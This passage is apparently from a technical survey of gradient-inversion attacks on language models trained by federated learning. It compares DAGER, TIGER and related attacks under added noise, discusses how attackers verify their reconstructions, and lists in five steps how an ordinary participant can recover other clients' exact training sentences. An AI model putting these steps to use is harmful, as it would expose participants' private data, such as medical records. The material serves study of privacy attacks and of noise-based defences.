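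They tested both attacks on Gemma 3, a trained 4-billion-weight language model from Google. Each sequence had 16 tokens. The table shows the single-token overlap score.

| Standard deviation of added noise | DAGER, 1 sequence | TIGER, 1 sequence | DAGER, 8 sequences | TIGER, 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 27.8 |
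| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

Without noise, DAGER and TIGER both recovered nearly all the text from a single sequence. A tiny amount of noise reduced DAGER's score to zero because the correct tokens no longer passed its test. Kalikman and colleagues kept the original threshold for the first layer, so DAGER might have recovered some text with a looser one. Storing gradients in a common 16-bit format also made DAGER fail, while TIGER's score for batches of four fell only from 99.1 to 94.5.

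Noise too small to harm a model's accuracy may still be a useful defence. At a noise level of 0.001, the highest in the attack tests, TIGER failed to recover most of the text in batches of eight. In a separate test, Gemma's accuracy stayed largely unaffected until the noise exceeded 0.01.

TIGER was less accurate on encoders, in which every token can affect every other. On a smaller Gemma encoder, it scored 90.8 for one sequence and 60.3 for 16, while LAMP scored 9.8 and 23.3. Noise of 0.00001 reduced TIGER's scores to 48.1 and 22.3.

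When a decoder learns to predict the next token, nothing follows the last token of a sequence, so that token's input embedding does not affect the loss and the gradient contains no information about it. Kalikman and colleagues left the last token out of their scores.

LoRA also limits the token test, because DAGER then works only if the number of tokens does not exceed the rank of the added matrices. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FedSpy-LLM*, combine the subspace with gradient matching to get around this limit. They penalize moving an embedding in directions that the gradient does not constrain, and report that the attack works with small sets of trainable weights like LoRA's.

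### Knowing when a reconstruction is correct

Most attackers cannot confirm that they have recovered the right data. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can judge whether a picture or sentence looks plausible, but not whether a row of numbers is right. Hospital records like those in the Swedish project are hard to check for this reason. Pictures can also look plausible and still be wrong when a generator has filled in the details.

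Some attacks provide a better check. One method for tables repeats the attack 10 to 30 times and treats values that match across runs as reliable, but the runs can all produce the same wrong value. SPEAR, an attack on fully connected ReLU layers, uses the zeros that ReLU creates in the output errors to separate the blended inputs exactly. It can verify its results with high probability if the batch has fewer examples than each input has values. Batches of images usually meet this condition, but batches from tables with few columns usually do not.

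A server that alters the model can extract more data, although *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that participants can often detect such changes.

Text allows a direct check without any tampering. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) describe an attack by an ordinary participant who sees only the shared model before and after a round. The participant works out the average gradient from the change in the weights and subtracts its own contribution. It then does the following:

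1. List the tokens that appear in the other participants' data.
2. Build candidate sentences from them, using the gradient of the output layer and the language model's own predictions.
3. Compute each candidate's gradient and compare it with the observed one, token by token.
4. Accept a candidate if at least three of its tokens match in two separate parts of the gradient, at about the same scale, and one of them is near the end.
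5. Subtract the gradients of the accepted sentences and repeat until no new ones appear.

A common word such as "the" may occur in many sentences, which mixes their contributions, so rarer words provide the clearest evidence. Each subtraction removes some of this mixing and can let the attacker verify more sentences.

The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly from gradients that covered up to four times as many tokens as an embedding has entries, and every sentence it accepted was correct. Existing attacks recovered no sentences in this range, where DAGER's test no longer rules anything out.

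The attack needs only the combined update, so hiding individual updates would not stop it. However, the attack assumes that each participant trains the whole model and sends a single gradient computed at the shared weights. Many local training steps would probably disrupt the comparison.
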